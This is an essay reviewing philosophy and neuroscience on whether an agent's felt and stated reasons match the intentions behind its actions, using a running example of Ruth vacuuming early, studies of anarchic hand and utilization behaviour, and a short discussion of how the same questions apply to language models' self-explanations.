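# Do an Agent's Felt Reasons Reveal the Intentions Behind Its Behaviour?

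## What it means for a felt reason to match an intention

People who do something on purpose can usually say why without first looking for evidence. Philosophers and psychologists have asked for decades how far to trust such answers. Neurologists have described patients who disown their own hand's movements. Experimenters have led volunteers to feel that they willed a movement that someone else forced, and shoppers in a well-known study gave sensible reasons for choices that probably had another cause. More recently, AI researchers have asked the same question about language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots, which also explain themselves on request. All of this work compares an agent's account of an action with whatever produced the action, so it needs a standard for when the two match.

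Suppose Ruth vacuums her flat at seven on a Saturday morning. When a friend asks why so early, she says she won't have time later. She is right about that, but the noise will also annoy the inconsiderate neighbour who sleeps on the other side of the wall. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* has much the same example, of someone who vacuums early for both motives at once.) What would make Ruth's answer a true explanation of why she vacuums so early?

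### The reason that did the work

A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. The American philosopher Davidson (2001) argued this in a paper first published in 1963 and reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events*. On his account, a reason consists of a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. The attitude and belief count as the reason the person acted because they caused the action.

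Other philosophers of the time thought that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, without citing a cause. Davidson replied with the case of a driver who raises an arm near a turning. The driver knows that he ought to signal and that this is how to do it, so the pattern is complete, but this doesn't show that he raised his arm in order to signal. In the lecture notes *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, Speaks (2004) observes that Davidson's main argument for causes is the lack of any real alternative. That is a fair argument, though someone could still find an alternative.

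Causing a movement isn't quite sufficient either. Davidson later imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His want and belief caused the movement, but he didn't choose it, and his want didn't guide it. An *operative intention* is therefore the state that both starts and guides an action, whether or not the agent is aware of it.

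*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to find out which state produced the behaviour without access to the agent's feelings. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would have found another action just as good, had that action been certain to bring about the same outcome. Ruth could have vacuumed in the evening instead of at seven. If she would happily have waited had her evening come free, her reason was lack of time. If she would still have vacuumed at seven, and would have waited only if evening noise were certain to annoy the neighbour just as much, her reason was spite.

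This test does not count known side effects as intended. In an example from Ward and colleagues, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still have wanted the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if the insurer were going to pay him anyway.

Mixed motives need a wider definition of intention, because each motive may be too weak to make the agent act alone. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and she would keep her money if she could get only one of these benefits. Ward and colleagues look for a set of outcomes that would together make the alternative just as good, where no smaller part of the set would be enough. All three benefits count as intended, but the charity's newsletter, which Alice also starts to receive, does not. By this standard,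 Ruth's answer could be true and still omit other outcomes she intended.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention inferred from behaviour agrees with intention defined by the agent's own beliefs and preferences, but their proof assumes that the agent is robustly optimal, meaning it reliably picks the best action as circumstances change. This is a weakness in the test, because Ruth may not meet that condition at seven on a Saturday.

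Her *felt reason* is distinct from her intention. It is the reason she sincerely believes she acted for. Her *stated reason* is the one she puts into words, and it may be sincere, mistaken or a lie. The friend hears only the stated reason and has to infer the rest from it.

A reason that would justify vacuuming at seven is a separate matter. Philosophers call a reason that favours an action "normative" and a reason in whose light the agent acts "motivating". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may reduce child obesity, which favours it, but the ministers introduce it to profit from their shares in a maker of low-sugar drinks. A good justification is therefore poor evidence about motive. A motivating reason is usually defined as a consideration that the agent takes to favour the act and that guides the act.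 In Ruth's case, different considerations may meet these two conditions, if she takes lack of time to favour vacuuming early but is guided by a consideration about the neighbour.

### "Did I do this?" and "Why did I do this?"

Ruth is certain that she was the one who switched on the machine. That confidence can fail separately from her confidence about her reasons. In *Philosophical conceptions of the self*, Gallagher (2000) distinguishes two parts of it. The *sense of agency* is the experience of starting and controlling an action, and the *sense of ownership* is the experience that a limb or body is one's own. People can't tell the two apart in ordinary voluntary action, but someone shoved from behind can, because she feels her own body lurch forward without feeling that she is causing it.

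In *Agency and Anxiety*, Gallagher and Trigg (2016) defend this distinction against Bermúdez, who regards the sense of ownership as a product of later reflection, and Grünbaum, who makes a parallel objection about agency. They also separate the feeling of agency during an action from the judgement a person makes about it afterwards. According to a recent review, *Predictive processes linking sense of agency and fatigue*, such judgements depend on beliefs, contextual cues and cultural frameworks as well as the movement itself. So an experimenter who asks people to rate how much control they had is collecting judgements, and can only infer the feeling.

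An agent's experience can fail to match the intention in three ways:

- An intended action feels unintended: people at a Ouija board push the pointer themselves and feel that it moves on its own.
- An unintended movement feels intended: someone thinks of a movement just before another person forces it, and believes she meant to make it.
- An action rightly feels like the agent's own but comes with the wrong reason: a shopper picks the right-hand pair of stockings because of where it lies, and credits the colour.

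The Ouija board and forced movement examples come from *Apparent Mental Causation* (Wegner and Wheatley, 1999), and both concern the question "did I do this?" Even these cases can be misclassified. Wegner and Wheatley call an action voluntary if a person could start or stop it on instruction, which requires less than intending to spell out a particular name. *The anarchic hand syndrome and utilization behavior* (Pacherie, 2007) explains that patients with anarchic hand, a neurological condition, accept the hand as theirs but disown what it does. Clinicians describe those movements as goal-directed but unintended. If they are right, the patient's feeling is accurate, and there may be no mismatch between feeling and intention.

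The stockings case raises a different question, "why did I do this?" A shopper who is wrong about why she chose a pair may still be right about who chose it. Bortolotti (2017) argues in *Stranger than Fiction* that such people know what their choices and attitudes are, and lack only key information about how they came to have them.

Writers on the subject often cite all these cases as evidence that people don't know their own minds. Wegner and Wheatley come close to this when they treat the misplaced feeling of will as an example of a general gap between mental processes and people's reports of them. This step needs an argument that people use the same kind of interpretation to work out whether they caused an action and why they did it. Perhaps they do. But on the model that Gallagher describes, the sense of agency comes from a rapid comparison between the intended movement and a copy of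 the command sent to the muscles. A fault in that comparison could leave a person's knowledge of her motives intact. Equally, someone who is very bad at explaining her purchases might always be able to tell whether she or the doctor moved her arm.

### Lying, confabulating and not knowing

Suppose Ruth got up out of spite, but tells her friend that she did it because of her schedule. If she knows about the spite and wants her friend to think better of her, she is lying. If she sincerely believes that her schedule was the reason, she is *confabulating*, which means giving a sincere explanation without access to the real cause. The lie and the confabulation would sound the same to her friend. Ruth could instead have admitted ignorance by saying "I don't know, I just felt like it". Or she could have known the reason and changed the subject, which is knowing without saying.

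Hirstein acknowledges in *Introduction: What is confabulation?* that the definition of confabulation is still controversial. Some researchers count a story as confabulation only if it is false. Bortolotti prefers to require only that the relevant evidence not support it, since someone without that evidence can still happen to be right. Her definition is more useful here because it makes confabulation depend on how a person arrived at an answer.

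Bortolotti also shows that an experimenter can hear the same explanation from three people when only one of them is confabulating. Suppose three shoppers each take the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it because she believed it was the brightest, so her explanation is true even though her belief is false. Roberto chose it because of its position but doesn't know this, so he confabulates. Swati also chose by position, but she hears the question as a request to defend her choice, so she mentions the kind of thing that makes stockings worth choosing and isn't trying to report a cause.

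Sylvia correctly named the belief that guided her choice, though that belief may itself be an effect of the pair's position, as Bortolotti allows. Requiring her to identify that cause too would be asking too much, because nobody can trace the origin of every belief they act on. Position explains Roberto's choice somewhat as jealousy explains why Othello kills Desdemona, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Both explanations are correct, but neither cites a consideration on which the man acted. Roberto gave a reason for picking that pair over the others when he had no such reason.

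### Accurate reports and grounded reports

Ruth could also be right by luck. Suppose she has read a lot of popular psychology and tells her friend, "I expect I'm getting back at the neighbour. People do." Suppose she is also right. Her report is then *accurate*, because it matches what drives her behaviour. A report is *grounded* if the state it describes causes it, so that changing the state would change the report. Ruth's report isn't grounded, because she based it on general knowledge of people and would have said the same thing if she had been vacuuming only for lack of time.

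In *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, Morris and Plunkett (2025) describe a similar case, in which a reader of *Thinking, Fast and Slow* correctly guesses that she is using a certain mental shortcut because she learned from the book that people generally do. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), who study language models, call accuracy "faithfulness" in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, and suggest the name "correct confabulator" for a model that has accuracy without grounding.

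Grounding matters even when a guess gives the right answer, because the guess works only as long as Ruth is typical. Morris and Plunkett expect grounded reports to stay accurate more often in unfamiliar situations, where stored general knowledge no longer helps. They offer this as an argument, not a finding, but it is hard to see why it would be wrong. Grounded reports can still be inaccurate. Ruth's might rise and fall with her spite but always understate it, like a bathroom scale that reads five kilos too low.

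Grounding also doesn't give Ruth any special authority. She might notice that she is banging the machine against the neighbour's wall and conclude that she must be angry. Her report would then depend on her anger, because the anger caused the banging, but her friend could hear the banging too. *Privileged access* is information about one's own states that an observer with the same external evidence lacks, and *introspection* is learning about those states in a way that outside observers cannot. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) apply this standard in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* to language models that estimate their own "temperature", the setting that controls how random their output is. They object that a third party could make the same estimate by prompting. Davidson held that people usually know their reasons without evidence or observation but can still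 be wrong about them, and theories of self-knowledge differ over how that is possible.

Researchers can ask most of these questions about a language model without assuming that it feels anything. Some internal state causes the model's choice, and the model can also produce a sentence about why it chose. Ward and colleagues designed their test of intention to cover language models, and it depends only on what would change the choice. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* quotes Comsa and Shanahan's definition, under which a model's self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. This definition is looser than the one above because it leaves out privileged access, and it doesn't mention feeling either. Researchers can observe only a model's stated reasons, so they have to leave felt reasons out and can no longer rely on sincerity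 as an easy way to tell a lie from a confabulation. They need other evidence, such as signs that the model has information about the real cause and uses it elsewhere while giving a different reason.

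## Theories of how agents know what they intend

Ruth's friend has to work out from what Ruth says why she was vacuuming at seven in the morning. Without seeming to work anything out, Ruth knows that she switched on the vacuum cleaner and has an answer ready when someone asks why. Theories of self-knowledge disagree about where these answers come from, and so about when to expect them to be wrong. Researchers who study movement have mostly tried to explain how Ruth knows that she switched it on, while philosophers have said more about how she knows what she intended.

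### The feeling of having done it

The comparator model grew out of research on how the brain controls movement. *Multisensory and Sensorimotor Integration in the Embodied Self* and *Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* both describe its steps, which in Ruth's case would run like this:

1. Ruth wants the machine on, and her brain computes a command for the hand movement that would press the switch.
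2. The command goes to her muscles. A copy of it, the "efference copy", goes to another part of the brain, probably the parietal lobe and cerebellum.
3. Her brain uses the copy to predict what she will feel and see as she moves.
4. Her hand moves, and signals come back from her muscles, skin and eyes.
5. Her brain compares these signals with the prediction. If they match, she feels that she made the movement. If they don't, the feeling weakens or disappears.

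The prediction saves time because a motor system that relied on feedback alone would be slow to respond to its own errors, as *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* points out. The sense of agency is almost a by-product, which may be why people seldom notice it. According to *From action intentions to action effects*, people notice it mainly when it breaks down, as when Ruth presses the switch and nothing happens.

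On this model, feeling no longer matches intention when part of the loop fails. A bad prediction would make Ruth's own movement feel foreign. If the comparison missed the lack of feedback, she would feel a movement that never happened. Some people paralysed on one side after brain damage report such movements and don't realise they are paralysed. *The ‘healthy side’ of anosognosia for hemiplegia* (Cocchini, Scandola and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Fotopoulou and colleagues used a rubber hand to test such patients. The patients tended to report movements that hadn't occurred when told to move the hand themselves, but could tell it was still when they only had to say whether the examiner was moving it. So they could process the feedback, but their intention to move seems to have overridden it. Cocchini and colleagues doubt that a faulty comparison is the whole explanation,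 because some patients who deny their paralysis still show signs of knowing about it when they attempt a task.

The model does not explain how agents know why they did something. Ruth's hand would press the switch in much the same way whether she acted out of spite or haste, and the feedback would match the prediction in both cases.

Wegner and Wheatley instead trace the feeling of willing an action to interpretation. If someone looking at a tree on a windless day repeatedly thought that a certain branch was about to move, and then saw it move each time, she would start to feel that she was moving it. Wegner and Wheatley propose that people come to feel that they move their own limbs in the same way. They feel that they willed an action when a thought comes just before it ("priority"), fits it ("consistency") and is its only apparent cause ("exclusivity"). The proper interval between thought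 and action is a guess, perhaps as short as three seconds, roughly how long a thought lasts before the mind wanders, or as long as thirty, the limit of short-term memory without rehearsal.

The feeling of will should weaken or disappear when any one of these conditions isn't met. A woman who thinks of tipping soup over her boss's head, forgets about it and then does it days later at a dinner party shouldn't feel that she willed it. Dowsers, who search for water with a forked stick, turn the stick by small movements of their wrists. They can't foresee how it will swing, so none of their earlier thoughts match what they see, and the stick seems to move by itself. Someone who knows that he eats crisps compulsively should feel less will as he opens the bag, because the compulsion is a rival cause.

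On this theory, unconscious processes produce the thought and the action. The processes that produce one may or may not be connected to those that produce the other. The feeling depends only on how the thought and the action appear to be related.

Nahmias (2005), in *Agency, authorship, and illusion*, accepts that the three conditions contribute to the feeling of agency but doubts that they are sufficient or necessary for it. Christina, a patient described by Oliver Sacks, lost the sense of where her body was and learned to move by watching herself. Her intentions preceded her movements and matched them, and the movements had no other apparent cause, yet she never recovered a normal sense of agency. A musician playing a well-rehearsed piece feels that she is playing it without having a separate thought before each passage. Christina's case suggests that signals from the body also matter,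 which fits the comparator model.

If so, the brain needs a way to combine bodily signals with how the situation looks. *The experience of agency* describes a proposal that the brain weights each cue by how reliable it is at the time. In models of perception, the weight is usually one divided by the cue's variance, a measure of how much the cue fluctuates by chance. If a signal from Ruth's muscles had a variance of 1 and the sight of her hand had a variance of 4, the raw weights would be 1 and 0.25, and the muscle signal would get 80% of the total weight. If her arm were numb, the balance would shift towards what she sees and already believes. According to *A Predictive Processing Model of Perception and Action for Self-Other Distinction*, Moore and colleagues found a shift of this kind, in which prior beliefs had more influence when predictive cues were absent.

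Internal cues normally seem to dominate. *Sense of agency in health and disease* cites Desmurget and colleagues, who stimulated the brains of seven patients during surgery. A current in the lower parietal lobe made patients feel an intention to move, and a stronger one convinced them that they had moved when they hadn't. A strong current in the dorsal premotor cortex produced real movements that the patients didn't feel. The comparator model has some trouble explaining the illusory movements, since feedback from a motionless limb should have contradicted the prediction. On the cue account, a strong enough internal cue outweighs that feedback.

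A theory that can adjust the weight of each cue can fit almost any result after the fact. *How aging shapes our sense of agency* found that older adults' sense of agency responded less to compelling external cues, and attributed this to heavier reliance on internal ones. That may be right, but a stricter test would first measure each cue's reliability and then predict the sense of agency from it.

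### Being aware of an intention

*What makes us conscious of our own agency?* observes that standard accounts list the representations and computations that cause a further representation, the sense of agency. But a brain can represent many things without the person being aware of them. If Ruth's brain has combined its cues and registered that she is the one vacuuming, something else has to explain why she is aware of it.

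Higher-order thought theory, which the philosopher David Rosenthal developed, is a general answer to that kind of question. Ruth's intention to annoy the neighbour is conscious only if she also has a thought to the effect that she intends to annoy him. This higher-order thought doesn't itself have to be conscious. (If it did, it would need a third thought about it, and so on without end.)

Since the intention and the thought about it are two different states, either can occur without the other, and the thought can be mistaken. If Ruth lacked the thought, she would act out of spite without being aware of it. If her thought were "I intend to save time", she would be sincerely wrong about her reason. She might even have a thought about an intention that doesn't exist, so that she seemed to herself to intend something she didn't. Cold control theory applies the same idea to hypnosis. The theory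 doesn't explain when these thoughts will be missing or mistaken.

In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argues that we learn about our own attitudes through what psychologists call mindreading, the ability we use to work out what others believe and want from what they do and say. On his account, Ruth perceives her situation, her own behaviour, and the words and images going through her head. Her mindreading faculty interprets all this quickly and unconsciously, and she comes to believe that she is vacuuming early to save time. She doesn't notice any interpreting, so the belief feels like direct knowledge.

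Carruthers allows that people can introspect their perceptions and images. Ruth therefore has privileged access to some of the evidence, such as a silent complaint about the neighbour, but not to the intention itself. His theory predicts that this extra evidence will usually help her identify her intention more accurately than her friend can, except when it is missing or misleading. It also predicts that a wrong answer will feel just like a right one to her.

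If Carruthers is right, anything that damages mindreading should damage self-knowledge too. Some researchers have claimed that people with schizophrenia can lose track of their own minds while still reading others', and that people with autism can have trouble reading others' minds while still knowing their own. Carruthers disputes both claims. His main positive evidence is that people often confabulate about their attitudes. This shows that people sometimes learn their attitudes by interpreting themselves, but his theory requires that they always do. Ruth might usually introspect her intentions and guess only when introspection fails.

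Sarah Paul holds a milder view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action, she proposes that people have special knowledge of their intentions and infer from these what they are doing. The inference is usually right because people usually carry out their intentions. On Paul's view, Ruth could be wrong about whether the machine is picking up any dust and still know what she is trying to do.

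### Knowing what one is doing without looking

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe denied that agents' knowledge of what they intend rests on evidence. For example, a teacher writing on a board knows what she is writing without having to look, while someone watching her has to look.

In Anscombe's best-known example, a man is moving his arm up and down. Asked why, he says he is working a pump. Asked why he is doing that, he says he is pumping water into a house, and asked why again, he says the water is poisoned and he wants to kill the people inside. Each answer gives a description under which his action is intentional. If he said he hadn't been aware of pumping water, he wouldn't be pumping it intentionally. So his knowledge of what he is doing is part of what makes it the action it is. That knowledge also sets the standard for the action, so if he means to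 work the pump and pulls the wrong lever, the mistake is in what he did.

This changes how we should describe some of the mismatches. A person at a Ouija board intentionally rests her fingers on the pointer, but on Anscombe's view she doesn't intentionally spell out a name, because she doesn't know that she is doing it. An operative intention that the agent doesn't know about is then close to a contradiction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes a similar view about reasons, that acting for a reason involves knowing an explanation of the action that cites that reason. The knowledge need not be conscious, so Ruth could still act out of spite without thinking about the spite. If she didn't know about it at all, it would be a cause of her vacuuming but not her reason.

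Davidson thought that people can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. He imagined a man who presses hard as he writes in order to make ten carbon copies. The man is not at all confident that he is succeeding, but if he is, he is surely making ten copies intentionally. Anscombe's defenders reply that if he can check the copies and try again, he knows that he is making ten, just as someone can know that she is crossing a road before she gets to the other side. If he has only one attempt, they say, success would be too lucky to count as intentional.

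That reply doesn't work for a case from John Schwenkler, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses. A man is filling one of several cisterns and knows that some of them are broken, but not which. His is sound. He is in full control and is filling it on purpose, yet the most he can say is that he thinks he is filling it. This seems a good objection to the strict view. Many philosophers hold a weaker view, such as that people normally know what they are doing, or that they know it under at least one description, and both of these are compatible with hidden motives.

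Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, also thinks that people can know their own minds without evidence, because they can make up their minds. He distinguishes theoretical questions about oneself, such as "What was I about to do?", which a person answers by discovering a state that already exists, from deliberative ones, such as "What am I going to do now?", which she answers by deciding. If someone asks Ruth whether she believes it will rain, she considers the weather, not herself. Moran calls the question about her belief "transparent" to the question about the rain. In his view, Ruth's answer has an authority that a friend's guess lacks, because she settles what she believes by weighing the reasons.

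Self-knowledge should therefore work best where deliberation controls the attitude, and fail where it doesn't. Moran discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can treat the matter as his to decide, or look at his record and predict that he will gamble again. Both points of view are legitimate, and he can use either to evade the other.

Ruth's friend, though, asks about something that has already happened. If Ruth treats this theoretical question as a deliberative one, she will find the best reasons for vacuuming at seven, which may not be the ones that moved her. Her errors should therefore lean towards reasons she approves of. In *Moran on Self-Knowledge, Agency and Responsibility*, Moya (2006) argues that Moran's account also seems inadequate for beliefs that people didn't form by deliberating, and suspects it of circularity or regress even for those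 they did. People rarely deliberate their way into spite, so Moran's method is least suited to revealing the motive Ruth would most need to discover.

### Is conscious will an illusion?

In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), Wegner drew a stronger conclusion from his theory. Because the feeling of will and the action can each occur without the other, he inferred that separate processes produce them, and that the feeling of consciously causing what we do is therefore an illusion.

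Wegner's claim is unclear, and Nahmias (2002), in *When consciousness matters*, considers three readings of it. Wegner might mean that no immaterial soul moves the body, but few psychologists or philosophers would disagree with that. He might mean that conscious states never affect anything, but he also says that the feeling of will helps people remember what they have done. Nahmias thinks the most likely reading is one he calls "modular epiphenomenalism". On this reading, the brain system that produces conscious intentions just before an action interprets behaviour but plays no part in producing it.

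Automatic writing and Ouija boards don't show that conscious intentions play no part in causing ordinary actions. Nahmias points out that something can happen without its usual cause, as when a car rolls downhill with its engine off, even though the engine drives it on the motorway. These cases may be odd precisely because they bypass the conscious intentions that guide ordinary actions. Benjamin Libet found that brain activity precedes the reported urge to move a finger, but this doesn't rule out a causal role for the earlier conscious decision to follow the experimenter's instructions.

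Even if Wegner is right that the feeling of will causes nothing, the feeling could still be reliable, just as a fuel gauge can show how much is in the tank without driving the car. Wegner and Wheatley concede that real and apparent causes "probably do tend to correspond" some of the time, though they don't estimate how often. They add that the feeling can indicate that the mind is causing an action, especially in someone who interprets herself well. Although Wegner calls the feeling an illusion, Sharlow notes in *Yes, We Have Conscious Will* that Wegner's book also calls it "the mind's compass" and grants that it is often accurate.

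Sharlow makes a similar point about explanations that people think of only afterwards. Someone who sees broken glass and tyre marks can correctly infer a car accident, and a brain might reconstruct the origin of its own actions quite well in the same way. How well it does so depends on the connection between the processes that produce the thought and those that produce the action. Wegner and Wheatley leave that connection open because it doesn't affect the feeling, but whether we should trust the feeling depends on it. If one process produces both the intention and the action, the intention will be a good sign of the action without having caused it.

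Wegner's evidence counts against the idea that the feeling of will is a direct and infallible view of the mind at work. But Nahmias argues that an experience is an illusion only if it represents something as having features it lacks, as when two lines of equal length look unequal. He doubts that acting comes with any feeling of infallibility, since people know from friends, novels and Freud that they sometimes mistake their own motives. He admits that people are probably overconfident, but he considers overconfidence a milder fault than illusion.

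The feeling can be wrong, but it doesn't follow that conscious will is an illusion. Researchers chose their cases because the feeling goes wrong in them, so we can't use those cases to estimate how often it goes wrong in ordinary life. This defence doesn't fully apply to reasons, since Nahmias himself regards it as well confirmed that people can be mistaken about why they do what they do.

### Predictions for the three mismatches

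The theories differ most over wrong reasons, which the comparator model and cue combination leave unexplained.

| Theory | Intended action feels unintended | Unintended movement feels intended | Right action, wrong reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparator model | The prediction is wrong or the feedback distorted | The comparison fails, or feedback happens to match a prediction | No prediction |
| Apparent mental causation | No fitting thought comes just before, or a rival cause is visible | A fitting thought comes just before, with no visible rival | A plausible thought gets the credit, if the theory extends to reasons |
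| Cue combination | Internal cues are weak, or outside evidence favours another cause | Misleading cues outweigh accurate ones | No prediction |
| Higher-order thought | No thought represents the intention | A thought represents an intention that doesn't exist | A thought represents the wrong intention |
| Self-interpretation | The evidence hides the intention | The evidence suggests an intention that isn't there | The evidence favours a more plausible reason |
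| Practical knowledge (Anscombe) | Ruled out, on the strict view, if the agent doesn't know what she is doing | Possible, but the agent has a false belief and not knowledge | A motive wholly unknown to the agent is a cause, not her reason |
| Deliberation | The intention formed without deliberation | The agent decides to move, but something else moves her | The agent gives a reason she endorses |

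## Patients whose hand acts against their will

In anarchic hand, a patient's hand reaches for something and holds on to it, while she complains that she never meant it to. Researchers disagree about whether some intention of hers is behind the movement. Her feeling is mistaken only if there is one, so anarchic hand may not be a case of an intended action that feels unintended, even though it looks like the clearest one.

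### Accepting the hand and disowning what it does

*Contextual bottom-up and implicit top-down modulation of anarchic hand syndrome* (Moro, Pernigo and colleagues, 2015) describes a 47-year-old woman, VR, who had bleeding in the brain after surgery on two aneurysms. At lunch her left hand would grab the food even though her right was managing well with a fork. Once, during an examination, her left hand slipped into the doctor's coat pocket, and she had to use her right hand to take things back from it. "This left hand is stealing and this one is giving back," she said, though she never doubted that the left hand was hers.

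She fits the definition of anarchic hand that Marchetti and Della Sala gave in 1998, which Pacherie quotes. The hand makes complex movements that are goal-directed and well executed but unintended, and the patient can't stop them at will. Patients often say that the hand seems to have a will of its own, but they accept that it is part of their body. Marchetti and Della Sala reserve the term "alien hand" for cases where patients feel that a hand doesn't belong to them. Anarchic hand is therefore a loss of the sense of agency, while alien hand in this narrow sense is a loss of the sense of ownership.

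Many clinicians still use "alien hand" or "alien limb" both for a hand the patient can't control and for one the patient doesn't recognise as their own. In *Post-stroke disorders of ownership and agency*, Cardile, Campana and colleagues (2025) reviewed 42 stroke patients from 33 studies, all selected because they couldn't control a hand. They ignored the published diagnoses and sorted the patients by whether they still recognised the hand as their own. Thirty-four (81%) did and eight did not.

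The symptoms depend on which part of the brain is damaged. Damage to the frontal lobes tends to cause grasping and groping, and damage further back can make the arm drift upwards. Damage to the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the brain's two halves, can make one hand interfere with what the other is doing. Cardile and colleagues found this damage in 33 of their 42 patients (79%), but only seven of those had no other damage. Doctors followed 15 of the 42 for at least six months, and only two of those recovered fully.

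Cardile and colleagues also conclude that purely callosal damage tends to spare the sense of ownership, but their own count doesn't support this very well. Three of the seven patients with purely callosal damage had lost that sense, compared with five of the other 35. With so few patients, the difference may be due to chance.

### Using whatever is there

The neurologist Lhermitte placed a pair of glasses in front of a patient, who put them on. Lhermitte then produced a second pair and a third, and the patient put those on too, wearing all three at once. Another patient, told that the examiner's flat was a museum, began commenting on the pictures, then found a hammer and nails and hung a painting. Lhermitte called this "utilization behaviour". The patients weren't surprised by what they had done. When Lhermitte asked why they had done it, they gave answers such as "I thought you wanted me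 to use them".

Pacherie finds the contrast with anarchic hand informative because behaviour in the two conditions is so similar. Nearby objects trigger a skilful action that the patient fails to hold back. The comparator, which matches predicted against actual feedback, seems to work in both groups. If it were the only source of the sense of agency, both groups should feel the same about their actions.

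Self-interpretation doesn't easily explain the difference either. Perhaps utilization patients no longer check their actions against their picture of themselves. Their explanations are oddly impersonal, mentioning duties and the examiner's wishes but never their own desires. Pacherie thinks this is partly right but leaves out what the patients can still do. Anarchic hand patients still form plans and struggle to stop the hand, whereas utilization patients are apathetic when nothing around them prompts them to act.

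Pacherie therefore suggests that willed actions come with a distinctive feeling of urge or effort, which arises in the system that turns plans into movements. On this view, anarchic hand patients still have a will but feel that it has no power over one hand. Utilization patients have lost the ability to will an action, so they can't experience one as unwilled. She supports this with a study in which electrical stimulation of the supplementary motor area, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobe, made patients feel an urge to move though they didn't move. The idea is plausible, though she offers part of it as speculation.

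Pacherie notes, citing work by Marcel, that healthy people also do things because an object is in front of them, especially when they are drowsy or have just woken up. Suppose Ruth goes into the kitchen for a bin bag and finds herself filling the kettle. She didn't mean to, but she would say that she wasn't thinking, not that her hand did it. Pacherie's explanation is that Ruth can put the kettle down as soon as she notices. If so, whether a movement feels like one's own depends both on how it began and on whether one can stop it.

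### Where the damage is

Pacella, Bertagnoli and colleagues (2024), in *Anarchy in the brain*, compared VR with two other patients, AA and BG. They recorded all three patients' symptoms two and four months after the brain damage, and AA's again at seven months. All three grasped things involuntarily, had trouble using both hands together and had a left arm that floated upwards. Yet their lesions shared only two voxels (the tiny cubes that make up a brain scan) of grey matter.

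The team then used scans of healthy people to estimate which nerve fibres each lesion had cut. Here the patients did overlap, as all three had probable damage to the back of the corpus callosum, to long tracts joining the front and back of the right hemisphere, and to the tract that carries commands down to the spinal cord.

This could explain how such different injuries produce similar symptoms. But all three patients had damage in the right hemisphere, and lesions can easily damage long tracts. The team didn't compare these patients with stroke patients who had normal control of their hands, and acknowledges that it couldn't control for lesion size. Damage to the shared tracts may therefore be typical of right-hemisphere strokes.

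In *Lesion Network Localization of Free Will*, Darby, Joutsa and colleagues (2018) traced a larger sample of 50 published lesions that had caused alien limb, defined as involuntary movements that patients said they weren't responsible for. They used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find which regions are normally active in step with each damaged spot. For 45 of the 50 lesions, these regions included the precuneus, which lies towards the back of the brain near the midline. The team did the same for 28 lesions that had left patients without the motivation to move or speak. All 28 were connected to a different region, the anterior cingulate cortex.

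These results suggest that starting an action and feeling responsible for it depend on different networks, but the method behind them is now disputed. According to VU Amsterdam, a team led by Martijn van den Heuvel found that the method repeatedly samples the same standard map of brain connections, so even randomly generated brain changes lead to the same general networks. The Transmitter's *Overdue debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* quotes one of its defenders, Siddiqi, who had once worried about the same similarity but became "absolutely convinced that the results were real".

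Darby and colleagues have a partial answer. They compared alien limb with hemichorea, in which people also move involuntarily but, by their account, still feel responsible for the movements. The link to the precuneus was specific to alien limb, and a pattern common to all lesions should have appeared in both groups. Even so, it would be unwise to rely heavily on this result until researchers settle the dispute.

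### A hidden intention or a triggered routine?

Lesion maps can't show whether VR in some sense meant to take the food. Pacella and colleagues call anarchic hand a disorder of the awareness of motor intention, and write that patients can't identify the source of the intention to move. That suggests there is an intention that the patient can't feel. But they also describe the core problem as a deficit in motor intention itself, which suggests there may be none.

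One argument for a hidden intention is that patients may feel too little agency even when they do intend a movement. Jenkinson, Edelstyn and colleagues tested this at Keele University with LX, a 26-year-old woman (*Anarchic hand with abnormal agency following right inferior parietal lobe damage*). After a bleed in her right parietal lobe, her left arm had pulled her hair, "strangled" her at night and taken food out of her supermarket trolley. She put her left hand behind a curtain and watched it on a screen, which showed either live video or a recording that did not match what her finger was doing. After each condition she rated her agency from −3 to +3, and the team compared her with eight healthy people.

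| What happened to LX's finger | What she saw | Her agency rating |
|---|---|---|
| She moved it | Her finger moving (live) | Lower than the healthy group's |
| She moved it | Her hand still (recorded) | Higher |
| She kept it still | Her finger moving (recorded) | Higher |
| The experimenter moved it with a string | Her finger moving (live) | Normal |

So LX had an abnormally weak sense of agency even when she willed a movement and saw it accurately. If she can fail to notice her own intention in those cases, her denial that she meant to take food from the trolley is weaker evidence that she didn't mean to.

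But her ratings stayed between −0.5 and +1, so she was unsure about her willed movements and didn't disown them. She also couldn't feel the position of her arm, and Jenkinson and colleagues suggest that she may have been guessing. Each agency score came from only two questions. Her ownership ratings were also low, although she had never denied in interviews that the arm was hers. The line between anarchic and alien hand may therefore be less sharp than the definitions imply.

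In *The medial frontal-prefrontal network for altered awareness and control of action*, Wolpe, Moore and colleagues (2013) found a related problem without asking patients how much control they felt. They studied 16 healthy people and ten people with corticobasal syndrome, a degenerative disorder that can cause alien limb. Participants pressed a button, heard a tone 250 milliseconds later and judged when they had pressed. People judge the press to be later when a tone follows it, which is part of an effect called intentional binding. The shift was 23 milliseconds in healthy people, 40 in the patients' less affected hand and 153 in their more affected hand. It was larger in patients with more alien limb symptoms (a rank correlation of 0.79).

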